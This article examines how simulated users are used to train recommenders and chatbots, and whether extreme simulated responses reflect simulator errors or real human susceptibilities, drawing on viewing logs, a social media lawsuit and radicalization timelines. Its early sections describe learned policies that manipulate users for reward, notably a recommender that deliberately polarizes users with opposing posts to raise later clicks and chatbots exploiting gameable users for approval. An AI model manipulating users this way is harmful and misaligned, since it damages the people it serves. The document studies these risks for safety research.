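# Extreme user behavior and the filtering of implausible responses in simulated users

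## What are simulated users, and why are some of their responses thrown out?

A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person while engineers train or test an AI system. Some simulated users are a few equations that calculate the probability of a click on a recommended video. Others are language models prompted with a description of a customer and asked to reply as that customer. The AI system may be a video feed, a news site, a shop's search engine or a chatbot, and its policy is the learned rule it uses to choose what to show or say. In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error. The system shows something, the simulated user responds, the system receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy toward whatever earned more reward.

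Training a policy on simulated users sometimes ends with a simulated user behaving very strangely, such as watching videos for most of the day or reversing its political beliefs within a week. Some real people behave strangely too, and a policy that has learned to bring out a behavior in simulation may be able to bring it out in them. Throwing the response out may therefore be a mistake, even though a fault in the program is the most obvious explanation.

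### Why policies train on simulated people

A system that learns by trial and error needs many trials. Running them on real customers costs money, takes days or months, and gives those customers a bad experience when the system makes mistakes, according to *Virtual-Taobao* (2018). Shi, Yu and colleagues instead built a simulator of shoppers from the records of hundreds of millions of customers of Taobao, a Chinese retail site, and trained a search policy inside it. On the real site, that policy brought in over 2 percent more revenue than policies from conventional supervised learning. More recently, *SimRec* (2026) trains a shopping assistant through whole conversations with users played by a language model, but acknowledges that their responses may not fully capture how real customers behave.

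Safety researchers also use simulated users because they can hardly test on real people whether a policy learns to manipulate its users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that designers should estimate how a recommender would change its users before deploying it, and at that stage designers have little besides a simulator to work with.

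### Preference dynamics

To show such changes, a simulator needs preference dynamics: a rule by which a simulated user's tastes, beliefs or habits change in response to what it is shown. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, use a very simple one for a reader of a news aggregator:

o(t+1) = α·o(0) + β·o(t) + γ·p(t)

Here o(t) is the reader's opinion on an issue after t articles, on a scale from −1 (wholly against) to +1 (wholly in favor). Her initial opinion, o(0), acts as a lasting prejudice. The article at step t takes a position p(t), either −1 or +1. The nonnegative weights α, β and γ add up to 1 and determine how much the prejudice, the current opinion and the new article, respectively, influence her next opinion. She clicks on an article with probability ½ + ½·o(t)·p(t), so she clicks more often on articles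 she already agrees with.

Suppose the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and the reader starts at 0.2. One favorable article moves her to 0.28. An unbroken run of them moves her toward a limit of 0.6, because her prejudice keeps pulling her back, and her probability of clicking on a favorable article rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If the modeler instead chooses to set α to zero and adds its weight to β, the same run of articles can make her an extremist, carrying her to 1, where she clicks on every favorable article she sees.

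Other modelers use different rules. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) catalogs several, including one in which a user's liking for an item grows after a click and shrinks when the user ignores it. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) starts from the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like what one sees more often, but notes that much of the evidence comes from meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who cannot read them. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) reports an earlier proof about biased assimilation, a rule by which people interpret new material in line with what they already believe. Under this rule, a population almost surely becomes polarized in the long run, even if the content is picked at random rather than by a recommender.

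The alternative is to learn the rule from data, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues do with records of what past users saw and chose. This makes the rule less arbitrary, but the data were collected under old policies. A new policy may lead users into sequences of content that nobody has seen before, and the rule's predictions for those sequences are guesses.

### Why reward gives a reason to change the user

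Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system has an incentive for a behavior when that behavior increases the reward it receives in training. The system doesn't need to want or plan the behavior. If clicks, watch time or approval increase reward, and some users click, watch or approve more than others, then making the others more like them also increases reward. In the model of Rossi and colleagues, an extreme reader produces more reward than a moderate one simply because she clicks more.

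*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) uses a thought experiment to show how indirectly a recommender could change users' tastes. A music service earns reward for every listen. Fans of Band C listen the most and fans of Band A the least, and people who come to like Band B also come to like Band C. A policy that tries enough combinations may end up playing Band B to fans of Band A until they become fans of Band C, even though each recommendation looks innocent. This strategy would not benefit a policy that counts only the next click, so the length of time over which a policy collects reward matters a great deal. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a recommender cannot make anyone addicted in a single step but could try to over many steps.

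An exploit here is a behavior a policy has learned that raises its reward by pushing the simulated user into an unusual response. Training chatbots on simulated approval creates the same incentive to exploit gameable users, meaning users whose positive feedback can be won through harmful behavior.

### The user tampering simulation

An early demonstration of such an exploit dates from 2021, when Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh released a preprint on what they call user tampering. The published version, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describes a recommender that offers a user thirty political posts, one after another. Each post comes from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A simulated user is nothing more than three probabilities of clicking, one per source, and there are five users:

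| Simulated user | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The policy receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. It has no access to the click probabilities, only to a running count of how many posts from each source it has offered and how many the user clicked. User preferences change by one rule. When a left-wing user receives a right-wing post, the probability that this user clicks on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same rule applies to right-wing users with the sides swapped. Kasirzadeh and Evans base the rule on field research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization.

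They trained the policy with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each possible action, drawing one of the five users at random for each run of thirty posts. For left-wing users, the policy that came out has three phases:

1. During roughly the first quarter of the run it profiles the user, offering mostly centrist and left-wing posts and recording which ones get clicks.
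2. In the second quarter it offers mostly right-wing posts, although the user rarely clicks on them. These posts polarize the user.
3. For the second half it offers mostly left-wing posts, which the user now clicks on more often than at the start.

Right-wing users get the reverse treatment. The policy does the same to users with more extreme profiles that never appeared in training.

A rough calculation shows why the middle phase increases total clicks. Showing the strong left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 of a click on average. Suppose that seven such posts (an invented number) raise this user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.4 to 0.75, the highest value the simulation permits. The policy loses about two clicks on those seven posts, then gains 0.35 of a click on each of the last fifteen posts, or about five clicks in all.

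The second phase depends entirely on the assumed polarization rule. Without it, right-wing posts to a left-wing user would only lose clicks, and a sensible policy would send few of them. Under the rule of Rossi and colleagues, the tactic would be counterproductive, because an opposing article pulls the reader toward its own side. The policy leaves the centrist alone because the assumed rule does not apply to centrists. That rule also gives a polarized user no way to become less polarized. Under other rules too, a policy that is rewarded for clicks and has a lasting influence on the user can discover that influence without anyone pointing it out.

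It is less clear how much the policy gained. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude policy that recommends posts at random for the first ten steps, then sticks to the source with the best record. The crude policy collected similar reward. They see this as a further cause for concern, because training kept converging on tampering when a less harmful policy would have done about as well. That seems fair, though the crude policy also polarizes its users a little, since about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side.

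The simulation caps every click probability at 0.75. In a footnote, the two researchers explain that a user who clicked on every post from a congenial source seemed to them "an extreme, and thus unrealistic, outcome". They call the limit arbitrary. The simulation they used to argue for taking manipulation seriously therefore already included a judgment about how extreme human behavior can be.

### Artifacts and susceptibilities

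Judgments of this kind are hard to avoid because simulators contain errors and policies learn to exploit them. A user who never tires is perhaps the clearest example. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) gives each simulated viewer a budget of 200 units of time. Watching a video uses up 4 units, less a bonus that grows with the video's appeal, and the session ends when the budget reaches zero. The bonus is always less than 4 units, so every session eventually ends. If the bonus could reach 4 units for a very appealing video, the budget would stop falling, and a policy rewarded for watch time could keep the viewer watching such videos for days without sleep. No person would do that, and the simulated viewer would do it only because of one badly chosen coefficient.

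A simulator artifact is a response that comes from an error in the simulated user and that no real person would give to the same input. Acting on it would be a waste at best. Shi and colleagues found that some policies did well on their virtual customers but poorly on real ones, particularly when the policy had moved far from anything in the historical records. They cut the reward whenever the policy took actions that were large by historical standards, and on the real site the policy trained with this penalty always beat the one trained without it. This is fairly good evidence that a policy will exploit a simulator's mistakes if nothing stops it.

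Simulators sometimes understate human responses as well as exaggerate them. *UserArena* (2026) tested the same two ranking policies on eight simulators and compared the results with a test on a live shopping site. The simulated difference in click rates between the policies ranged from 0.004 to 2.154 times the real difference, and six of the eight simulators understated it. These are differences between averages, so we can learn little from them about unusual individuals, but they are a reason not to assume that a simulated response must be stronger than the human one.

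The opposite of an artifact is a genuine susceptibility, a weakness that some real people have and that the same policy could exploit. A response can be genuine even if only one person in a thousand would give it. The size of a response doesn't determine whether it is genuine, since a mild response can also be an artifact.

A plausibility filter is a rule that discards simulated responses judged too extreme to be human, and the plausibility threshold is the value at which it starts discarding them. The ceiling in the user tampering simulation serves the same purpose in advance by making higher values impossible. A false dismissal occurs when the filter discards a response that reflects a genuine susceptibility; the exploit then stays in the policy and affects real users after release. A false alarm occurs when the filter lets through an artifact, a response no real user would give, and the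 developers act on it, perhaps by withdrawing a useful policy. Lowering the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more false dismissals.

### From one hour a day to fourteen

In an invented example, a company trains a policy for a feed of short videos, with minutes watched as the reward. One of its simulated users starts out watching for 1 hour a day. Under the learned policy, this rises to 14 hours a day within ten days, a growth of about 30 percent a day. That is physically possible, since it leaves ten hours a day for sleep and everything else.

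The simulator may model tiredness too weakly or not at all, and the policy may be exploiting that flaw. Or the policy may order videos in a way that some real people would find very hard to stop watching. The record of the training run could look the same in both cases. A real person might also watch this feed for six hours rather than fourteen, in which case the simulator overstates the viewing time but the exploit still works on real people. Before the engineers discard the response, they need to know whether any real people would respond similarly to the same feed, and how many would.

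## How extreme do compulsive use and binge consumption get?

Usage records can partly answer whether any real person would watch a feed for 14 hours a day. People often confuse three measures of heavy use: the longest single day, the average over weeks or months, and how fast use grows. The simulated user in the invented example watches for 14 hours on the tenth day, averages about five hours a day up to that point, and increases their viewing by 30 percent a day. A real person can match one of these figures and fall far short of the other two. For example, someone who spends a sick day in bed with a phone may watch for 14 hours that day but average half an hour a day overall.

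Logs are better evidence of use than users' memories. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (Yang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which TikTok users overestimated their time on the app, and Facebook users overestimated their time but underestimated their number of visits. Platforms rarely give researchers their logs, but European privacy law entitles people to a copy of the data a platform holds on them, and researchers can pay them to donate it.

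### Average time on short-video apps

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) covers the histories of 347 TikTok users, with 9.2 million video views between July 2020 and February 2022. The median participant spent 27 minutes a day on the app. A quarter spent less than 14 minutes, and a quarter spent 48 minutes or more. The standard deviation was 31 minutes. A standard deviation larger than the median usually means that a few people used the app far more than the rest, but the quartiles don't show how much more. The sample is also unusual because 52 percent of the participants came from Africa, although the recruitment advertisements targeted Americans.

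These figures are calculated from each person's daily average, which hides extreme single days. Someone who watches for 20 minutes on 179 days and for 14 hours on one day averages 25 minutes a day, slightly less than the median participant.

How researchers calculate viewing time also affects the upper end. TikTok's file lists when each video started but not when the viewer stopped, so researchers infer the duration from the gap before the next video. Zannettou and colleagues treat any gap above 105 seconds as a break and leave out the last video before it, while Yang and colleagues set the limit at 181 seconds. These limits exclude time when a phone was left playing unattended, but they also exclude some long videos that people watched.

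Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether people who show signs of addiction also stand out in the logs. They surveyed 1,590 regular TikTok users in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area, using six questions adapted from a scale for Facebook addiction. The questions cover matters such as failed attempts to cut down and conflict with the rest of life. Participants counted as highly likely addicted if they scored at least 3 out of 5 on four or more questions, or if they agreed that they were addicted. That came to 27 percent of the sample, and 39 percent of those aged 18 to 24. Of the people surveyed, 107 then donated histories covering at least 90 days:

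| Group | Mean daily viewing | Mean session | Mean time between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly likely addicted | 1 h 27 min | 8.6 min | 4 to 5 h |
| Moderately likely addicted | 1 h 2 min | 7.9 min | 4 to 5 h |
| Less likely addicted | 50 min | 8.1 min | 9 h |

The people who felt most compelled to use the app opened it more often than the least addicted group and did more of their viewing at night, but they did not stay longer per visit. At 8.6 minutes per session, a 14-hour day would take 98 sessions with hardly any time between them. A day that long would need long unbroken sessions, not just more of the short visits that compulsive users made in this sample.

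Time alone is also a poor guide to addiction. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify users who were highly likely to be addicted from their viewing patterns, and it found fewer than half of them. The researchers point out that addiction is usually defined by harm, not amount of use. Someone may watch for three hours a day without trouble, while someone else watches for one hour and fails an exam because of it. A simulator that records only minutes watched would miss the second person.

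A much larger dataset comes from a Chinese short-video platform with nearly 700 million monthly users. *Can't Stop Scrolling*, by Wang, Sukiennik and colleagues, describes 10,111 users labeled for addiction and over 1.3 billion interactions with videos. Only 239 people took the addiction survey, and a classifier trained on their answers labeled everyone else. The paper reports that addicted users watch for longer, especially late at night. The finding that they watch more is partly circular, because the classifier used daily watch time as one of its features.

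The labels are suspect for another reason. Of the surveyed users whom the scale classed as addicted, 66 percent were severe cases, compared with 94 percent of all users classed as addicted in the expanded dataset. The classifier that separated severe from mild cases was right only 59 percent of the time on average in testing. The logged watch times may be sound, but the study gives little basis for estimating how many people are severely addicted.

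The highest average for any group of short-video users comes from a study in which *Washington Post* journalists and researchers followed 800 American TikTok users. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025), a summary of the study for parents, reports that the heavy users watched for around four hours and opened the app about 20 times a day, and that both figures stayed fairly steady over five months. A simulated user who settles at four hours a day is therefore typical of heavy users. Some of the group must have averaged more than that, but the group average doesn't show how much more.

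### How long do binges last?

Television series are useful for studying long sessions because viewing can be counted in episodes. It is hard to say how many episodes make a binge. Netflix has described two in a row as binge-watching, whereas people commonly picture a whole season in a day.

In *Just One More*, Trouleau, Ashkan and Ding (2016) identify binges as sessions that depart from normal viewing, rather than by a fixed number of episodes. They fitted a statistical mixture model to playback records from a video-on-demand service. A mixture model treats a population as several groups, each with its own typical behavior, and estimates each group's size and the probability that a given viewer belongs to it. They use the model and outside influences on viewing to predict how many episodes someone will watch in a session and whether they will start another episode.

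A simplified example with invented numbers shows the advantage. After the first episode, a light viewer watches one more on average, and a heavy viewer watches four more. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of events, the chance of watching at least six episodes in total is 0.4 percent for the light viewer and 37 percent for the heavy viewer. A fixed threshold would treat the two six-episode sessions alike, even though such a session is very unusual for the light viewer and fairly normal for the heavy viewer.

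The model also allows for censored data, meaning records that end before the behavior would have ended by itself. For example, a viewer who reaches the last available episode might have watched more. The usual remedy is to treat the recorded number as a minimum and use the probability of watching at least that many episodes instead of exactly that many. Censoring matters when comparing television with a video feed that doesn't run out, because the longest binge in a set of television records may reflect the length of the season more than the viewer's limits.

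van Es and Nguyen (2025), in *Binge-Watching Netflix?*, give some of the results from that earlier study. In records of 3,488 users over 16 months, binges made up 22.2 percent of sessions. About 64 percent of users binged at least once, and 11 percent had at least one "hyper-binge". Trouleau and colleagues found that bingeing was not a consistent habit, so a user who watches moderately for months and then has one enormous session is not, on this evidence, a strange kind of person.

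Van Es and Nguyen obtained the 2023 viewing records of 126 Dutch Netflix subscribers. They treated a session as over after an hour without activity. A session counted as a binge if it contained at least three items, if the viewer watched at least two of them nearly to the end, and if most came from the same show. By this lenient definition, 32.2 percent of sessions were binges, and 92 percent of the subscribers had at least one. The median binge lasted 2.1 hours, well below the average of five hours per sitting that American binge-watchers reported in a 2016 survey by the consultancy Deloitte.

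Defining a binge as at least three fully watched episodes cuts the proportion to 14.8 percent of sessions, and requiring six cuts it to 2.8 percent. Van Es and Nguyen conclude that bingeing is common but less frequent and less extreme than its reputation suggests. Yet 42 percent of the subscribers had a six-episode session at least once during the year, so how unusual such a session seems depends greatly on whether one counts sessions or people.

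The longest reported binge lasted just under five hours. That figure appears to exclude eight outliers, which were dropped under a conventional rule that removes values far from the middle half of the data. If so, the study applied a plausibility filter to real people and discarded the sessions that would be most useful for judging a simulated user. The logs can also overstate how long one person watched, because households share accounts and some people leave Netflix running while they do something else.

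The upper end of viewing is more puzzling in a larger dataset. For *A Real-world Dataset of Netflix Videos and User Watch-Behavior*, Lall and Sivakumar paid 1,060 people for a year of viewing history each. They report that 75 percent of users watched at most 4.5 episodes on a day when they watched anything. The most active 17 percent, who watched over 800 episodes that year, averaged 5.3 episodes, or 2.9 hours, per viewing day. In one calculation, they use a maximum of nine episodes in a day.

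These figures do not fit the total of 1.63 million episodes. Even if every other user had watched the maximum for their category, the most active 17 percent would have to have watched over a million episodes, which is about 5,700 each, or nearly 16 a day for the whole year. The total may be wrong, some histories may cover more than a year, or the averages may leave out the heaviest viewing. The records also contain dates but no times of day, so one long sitting looks the same as several short ones. For both reasons, the upper end of this dataset is its least reliable part.

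Two trade press reports suggest that about 1 percent of viewers go on very long binges, which would be ten thousand people on a service with a million subscribers. Neither report is careful research. Streaming Media's *Binge Watching Usually Limited to 2 or 3 Streamed Episodes* cites a claim by the video analytics company Conviva that 87 percent of viewers watch three episodes or fewer at a time and 1 percent watch ten or more. VODzilla.co's *The delicate formula for binge-watching* (2015) reports that 1 percent of Netflix's European subscribers watched all 13 episodes of the second season of *House of Cards* in a single weekend, which is about eleven hours of viewing at around 50 minutes an episode.

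People can binge for a long time without losing control. *Going Viral, Binge-Watching, and Attention Cannibalism* (Grimshaw, 2020) models how people get through a newly released season, and has to treat "binge racers" separately from everyone else because they finish it in one day, which is hard to do without keeping the day free. In the Dutch records, binges were more frequent at weekends and around holidays, and Sunday afternoon was the most popular time. This pattern suggests that many people fit their binges into free time, and some probably plan them, though viewing logs don't record intentions. The same eleven hours could be a treat for one viewer and a relapse for another, and a policy rewarded for watch time would earn the same reward from both.

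### The 16-hour day in the K.G.M. case

The longest single day of use in this evidence is 16 hours on Instagram, two hours more than the simulated user's day. The figure comes from trial evidence in a lawsuit by a young woman identified publicly as K.G.M., who sued several social media companies, arguing that they had designed their apps to hook young users. TikTok settled in late January 2026, and her claims against YouTube and Instagram's owner, Meta, went to a jury in Los Angeles.

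In his testimony, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, distinguished "problematic use" from clinical addiction and described the 16-hour day as problematic use. The distinction has some basis in medicine. Yang and colleagues note that the American diagnostic manual of 2013 recognizes only gambling as a behavioral addiction. But engineers who want to know whether a person can spend most of a waking day on a feed need the number of hours, regardless of the diagnosis.

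The jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently and that this had harmed K.G.M.'s mental health. A civil jury decides whether a claim is more likely true than not. Under California law, the defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm, so jurors can find a company liable even if they accept that family trouble or an earlier illness also contributed. A verdict can also change on appeal.

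The testimony is good evidence that a 16-hour day of use can happen, but much weaker evidence that a learned policy produced it. Even a verdict that survives every appeal would leave the scientific question of cause mostly open, because a trial has no comparison group and nobody can observe the same girl growing up without Instagram. A finding about the platform's design as a whole also wouldn't separate the effect of the ranking policy from that of notifications, messages from friends or endless scrolling. Lawyers choose plaintiffs with severe problems, so one such case can't be used to estimate how many users have 16-hour days.

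### How much use comes from a lack of self-control?

Randomized experiments are better for identifying causes. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports one with about 2,000 American smartphone users. An app on their phones recorded their use of six kinds of software, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, so the results do not depend on participants' memory.

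The researchers randomly assigned two treatments separately. In the first, they offered some participants money to reduce their social media use for about three weeks. These participants' use stayed below the comparison group's for weeks after the payments stopped, whereas it should have returned to its old level immediately if social media were not habit-forming. In the second, some participants received a tool for setting daily time limits on their own future use. They used the apps about 16 percent less, though people with perfect self-control would not need such a tool.

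Allcott, Gentzkow and Song then fitted an economic model to these responses, in which people may use their phones more than they would have chosen in advance. They estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. The figure depends on the model's assumptions about how habits form and how well people foresee them. It is also an average over fairly ordinary users, so it does not imply that 31 percent of a 16-hour day is unwanted. The proportion might be far higher for someone like K.G.M.

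Even so, the experiment makes it hard to argue that a simulator is broken when its simulated users watch for longer than they planned, since ordinary people do this every day. The experiment can't show how much a particular recommendation policy adds to that extra viewing, because the researchers varied payments and time limits but didn't change the feeds.

### How quickly does use grow?

Logged use grows much more slowly than 30 percent a day, at least for groups. Gallagher reports that the *Washington Post*'s light users began at 32 minutes a day and reached 45 minutes after one week, 54 after one month and 71 after five months. Their use grew about 5 percent a day in the first week, under 1 percent a day for the rest of the month, and about 0.2 percent a day after that. Over the five months, they went from opening the app four times a day to eight.

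Zannettou and colleagues found a similar rise among TikTok users. Their participants averaged 29 minutes on their first day and over 50 minutes after 120 active days, an increase of roughly half a percent a day. This probably overstates how much the average newcomer's use grows, because the researchers recruited only people who were still on TikTok and so missed anyone who tried the app, disliked it and left. The averages also exclude days without any viewing.

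Heavy use can also decline. In the Chinese data, the number of users whom the classifier labeled addicted fell gradually over ten months, and users who lost the label had sharply reduced their watch time. The second result is expected given how the classifier works, but the drop in watch time is real behavior. A simulated user whose habit can only strengthen, as polarization does in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, cannot cut back as some real heavy users do.

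Group averages can still hide very fast growth in a few people. If 95 percent of the light users had stayed at 32 minutes while the other 5 percent had gone to 14 hours, the group's mean would be about 72 minutes, almost exactly what Gallagher reports after five months. This surely did not happen, but the published averages alone cannot rule it out. Ruling it out would take individual histories, and the researchers who have them could calculate each person's steepest ten-day rise.

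Individuals can change their viewing from one day to the next much faster than the simulated user did. Lall and Sivakumar use a burstiness score to measure how uneven a person's viewing is across days. The score is B = (σ − m)/(σ + m), where m is the person's mean number of episodes and σ is the standard deviation. It approaches −1 for someone who watches the same amount every time and rises above 0 when σ exceeds m. They found that the most active viewers were also the most uneven. A person could plausibly watch one episode on Friday and seven on Saturday, which is an increase of 600 percent in a day. The simulated user's increase of 30 percent a day is unusual because it continues for ten days in a row, and none of the groups in these logs sustained anything close to that.

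## How fast can people radicalize or change their beliefs?

No one logs beliefs the way apps log viewing time, so researchers who study how fast people change their minds rely on traces such as posts, new friends, new habits and, eventually, arrests. The most detailed records concern radicalization, which *The Use of Social Media by United States Extremists* (Jensen, James and colleagues, 2018) defines as the process by which someone adopts an ideology that promotes violence for political, economic, religious or social goals. The recorded speed of radicalization gives some indication of how plausible it is for a simulated user to reverse their political beliefs within a week.

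### Timelines from court records

*A Behavioral Study of the Radicalization Trajectories* (Klausen, 2016) reconstructed the histories of 135 Americans who took up jihadism, a militant Islamist ideology, while living in the United States. Most had been prosecuted. Trained coders searched court papers, online posts and interviews with relatives for 24 kinds of behavior, and noted the month in which each first appeared. The study measured the time from a person's first sign of interest in jihadist ideas until they left to join a group abroad, died in connection with a terrorist act, or were arrested on charges that led to a conviction.

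The median time from start to finish was 50 months. The slowest quarter took more than seven years, and the fastest quarter typically took one to two. (Klausen calls the 50 months a median in some places and a mean in others, which is unfortunate when a few people take a decade.)

Only part of that time went into changing beliefs. In the first stage, which had a median length of 12.5 months and an average of about two years, people explored the ideology without yet changing how they lived. In the second, they changed their way of life, found like-minded friends and began to talk of taking action. With the slowest tenth left out, the two stages together typically took 15 months for people who began before 2010 and 6.25 months for those who began later. People spent much of the remaining time looking for a way to act. One group of school friends near Boston began watching Al Qaeda videos in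 the 1990s and spent over a decade trying to take action. The first stage is the closest match to a change in a simulated user's beliefs, and even that usually took about a year.

Only four of the 135 went from start to finish in six months or less, and none took less than four months. One of the four was a 20-year-old student in Mississippi who converted to Islam in April 2015. By May, her social media posts had attracted the FBI's attention, and she and her fiancé later tried to fly to Turkey on their way to Islamic State territory. Klausen reports that in all of the fastest cases, friends or relatives drew the person in and the internet was never the main influence. That description fits the fiancé better than the student, who told the FBI that she had taken the lead.

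*Dynamic, Graph-Based Risk Assessments for the Detection of Violent Extremist Radicalization Trajectories* (Jayasumana and Klausen, 2021) extended this work to 299 American and British jihadists and found that they took a median of 24 months to reach the point of action. The mean was 34 months because a few people took much longer. Jayasumana and Klausen also write that most people reach this point in less than a year, which contradicts their median.

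For comparison, they coded 21 violent "incels", men in a misogynist online movement whose members call themselves involuntarily celibate. The incels always acted alone, and none is known to have met another in person, yet their median was 36 months. The difference from the jihadists could be due to chance in such a small group, but it doesn't support the idea that people who radicalize alone online do so especially fast.

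Jensen and colleagues used a separate database of American extremists to measure the time between first exposure to extremist beliefs and the first attempt to travel, among those who tried to fight abroad. It averaged about 18 months in 2005 and 13 months in 2016.

| Source | Group | Typical time to action |
|---|---|---|
| Klausen | 135 American jihadists | 50 months (median) |
| Klausen | Those who began before 2010 | 64 months (median) |
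| Klausen | Those who began in 2010 or later | 18.5 months (median) |
| Jayasumana and Klausen | 299 American and British jihadists | 24 months (median) |
| Jayasumana and Klausen | Those who only went abroad to fight | 14.5 months (median) |
| Jayasumana and Klausen | 21 violent incels | 36 months (median) |
| Jensen and colleagues | American foreign fighters, 2005 | 18 months (mean) |
| Jensen and colleagues | American foreign fighters, 2016 | 13 months (mean) |

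### Has radicalization become faster?

Some of the drop from 64 to 18.5 months in Klausen's data is an inevitable result of how she compares the groups. Her records run to about 2015, so someone who began radicalizing in 2012 and needed eight years to act would not appear in them.

Suppose that, whatever year they begin, half of all recruits take one year to act and the other half take eight. By the end of 2015, everyone who began between 2001 and 2007 has acted, after an average of four and a half years. Among those who began between 2010 and 2014, only the faster half has acted, after one year. Radicalization would seem to have become much faster, although nothing about the recruits had changed.

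The figures from Jensen and colleagues have a different weakness. Their data include 116 people who only tried to fight abroad over those twelve years, or about ten a year, and the yearly averages vary considerably, so a five-month difference between the first and last years is weak evidence of a trend. They do see a gradual decline across the whole period, which they tentatively link to social media, but they call the evidence preliminary.

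Radicalization has probably still sped up somewhat. Klausen attributes the acceleration partly to recruitment through social media, partly to the Islamic State's policy of accepting any volunteer, and partly to police breaking up plots sooner. The last two could shorten the timeline without making anyone change their beliefs faster, because accepting any volunteer makes it easier to act on a belief, and an early arrest ends the timeline sooner. Among the 26 people in her study who began online in 2010 or later, ten were arrested after contacting an undercover agent.

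### Officials' reports of days and weeks

Security officials now describe much faster cases. In August 2024, the head of ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency, raised the country's terrorism threat level. In *National Terrorism Threat Level*, Burgess (2024) warned that more Australians were radicalizing, and doing so faster, and that some turned to violence with almost no warning. Six months later, in *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2025*, Burgess (2025) said the process can take "days and weeks rather than months and years".

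Others have since made similar claims. In May 2026, Krissy Barrett, the commissioner of the Australian Federal Police, told senators that radicalization was happening in days in some cases, according to Wong and Garbutt-Young's *Online spaces, social media speeding up radicalisation*. One of her senior officers said the same about children, according to UA.News' *Australian police warn children can be radicalized online within days*, which cites an Australian broadcaster. In Europe, ICCT's *In the Media* (2026) summarizes an article by the analysts Thomas Renard and Colin Clarke, who write that minors are radicalizing online in weeks. LBC's *Children as young as 10 being radicalised online* quotes the boldest claim, from Laurence Taylor, head of counter-terrorism policing in Britain, who said it can happen "in minutes or hours".

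These officials and analysts are describing individual cases, and none of them gives the number examined, the date each one began, or the proportion that took days. Wong and Garbutt-Young report that 19 of the 32 people charged in Australia over violent extremist material were 17 or younger, and Cook (2026), in *A third of terror suspects arrested in the EU last year*, reports that about a third of the 486 people arrested in 2025 were under 18. But young suspects did not necessarily radicalize quickly. European figures are especially scarce for nihilistic violent extremism, the officials' term for violence with little or no ideology behind it. Renard and Clarke see it as part of the change they describe, but Europol, the EU's police agency, keeps no statistics on it.

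Claims of rapid radicalization are also about a decade old. Klausen, Campion and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Behavioral Model of “Homegrown” Radicalization Trajectories*, quote an unnamed FBI official who said that the opportunity to intervene was "a matter of days, not weeks". Klausen's larger study then found that radicalization took a median of 50 months, and no case took less than four months. The official may well have meant the final period before an attack, because police often learn of a suspect only then.

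This history is a reason to treat the recent statements with caution, but not to ignore them. Intelligence officers see files that no researcher can read, and their cases are ten years newer and involve far more teenagers. One well-documented case would show that a change within days is possible, but not how common it is, as with K.G.M.'s 16-hour day on Instagram.

### When does radicalization begin?

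Klausen and colleagues found it much easier to date the end of a radicalization than its start. They worked backwards from the arrest or the act, looking for earlier and earlier signs of commitment. They scored each date for precision: 1 for an exact date, 2 for one accurate to within a month, and 3 for an estimate that could be off by up to three months. A four-month case whose starting date scored 3 could have lasted anywhere from one to seven months. With errors of that size, the method could hardly identify a radicalization that took ten days, so the lack of such cases in the court records is weaker evidence against rapid radicalization than it first appears.

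Offenders' own accounts of how long they took to radicalize can also be unreliable. Douglas McCain, the first American to die fighting for the Islamic State, wrote in 2014 that he had converted ten years earlier. Klausen found that McCain kept committing offenses his new faith forbade, and that he became serious only in 2010, when he began spending time with a partly radicalized group of friends in San Diego. She estimates that he took about four years to radicalize and suspects that he rewrote his past to fit his new beliefs.

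A quick move to violence can also follow a long-held grievance. Elton Simpson, who attacked an exhibition of cartoons of Muhammad in Texas in 2015, had held extremist views for close to a decade. Online contact with British fighters in Syria seems to have spurred him to act. A police officer who first heard of Simpson through those messages might say he radicalized in weeks, although his beliefs had hardly changed.

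Some of the fast cases among teenagers may not involve a change of worldview. Burgess said in 2025 that many of the minors his agency had investigated had no clear or coherent ideology beyond an attraction to violence. A 14-year-old with no earlier convictions to replace can pick up symbols and slogans in a week. Such cases are poor evidence that someone with settled political views could reverse them as quickly.

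All these records leave out people the authorities never caught. Someone who adopts an extremist ideology in two weeks and drops it a month later will probably never appear in a court file. Burgess mentioned several teenagers who had advocated mass-casualty attacks and then turned away from extremism. If rapid changes are also the most likely to fade, court records make belief change look slower than it is.

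### Do recommenders cause the change?

The exploits described earlier, such as Kasirzadeh and Evans's user tampering policy, work by changing what people believe or want, so it matters whether real recommenders have done this. Researchers have examined YouTube most closely.

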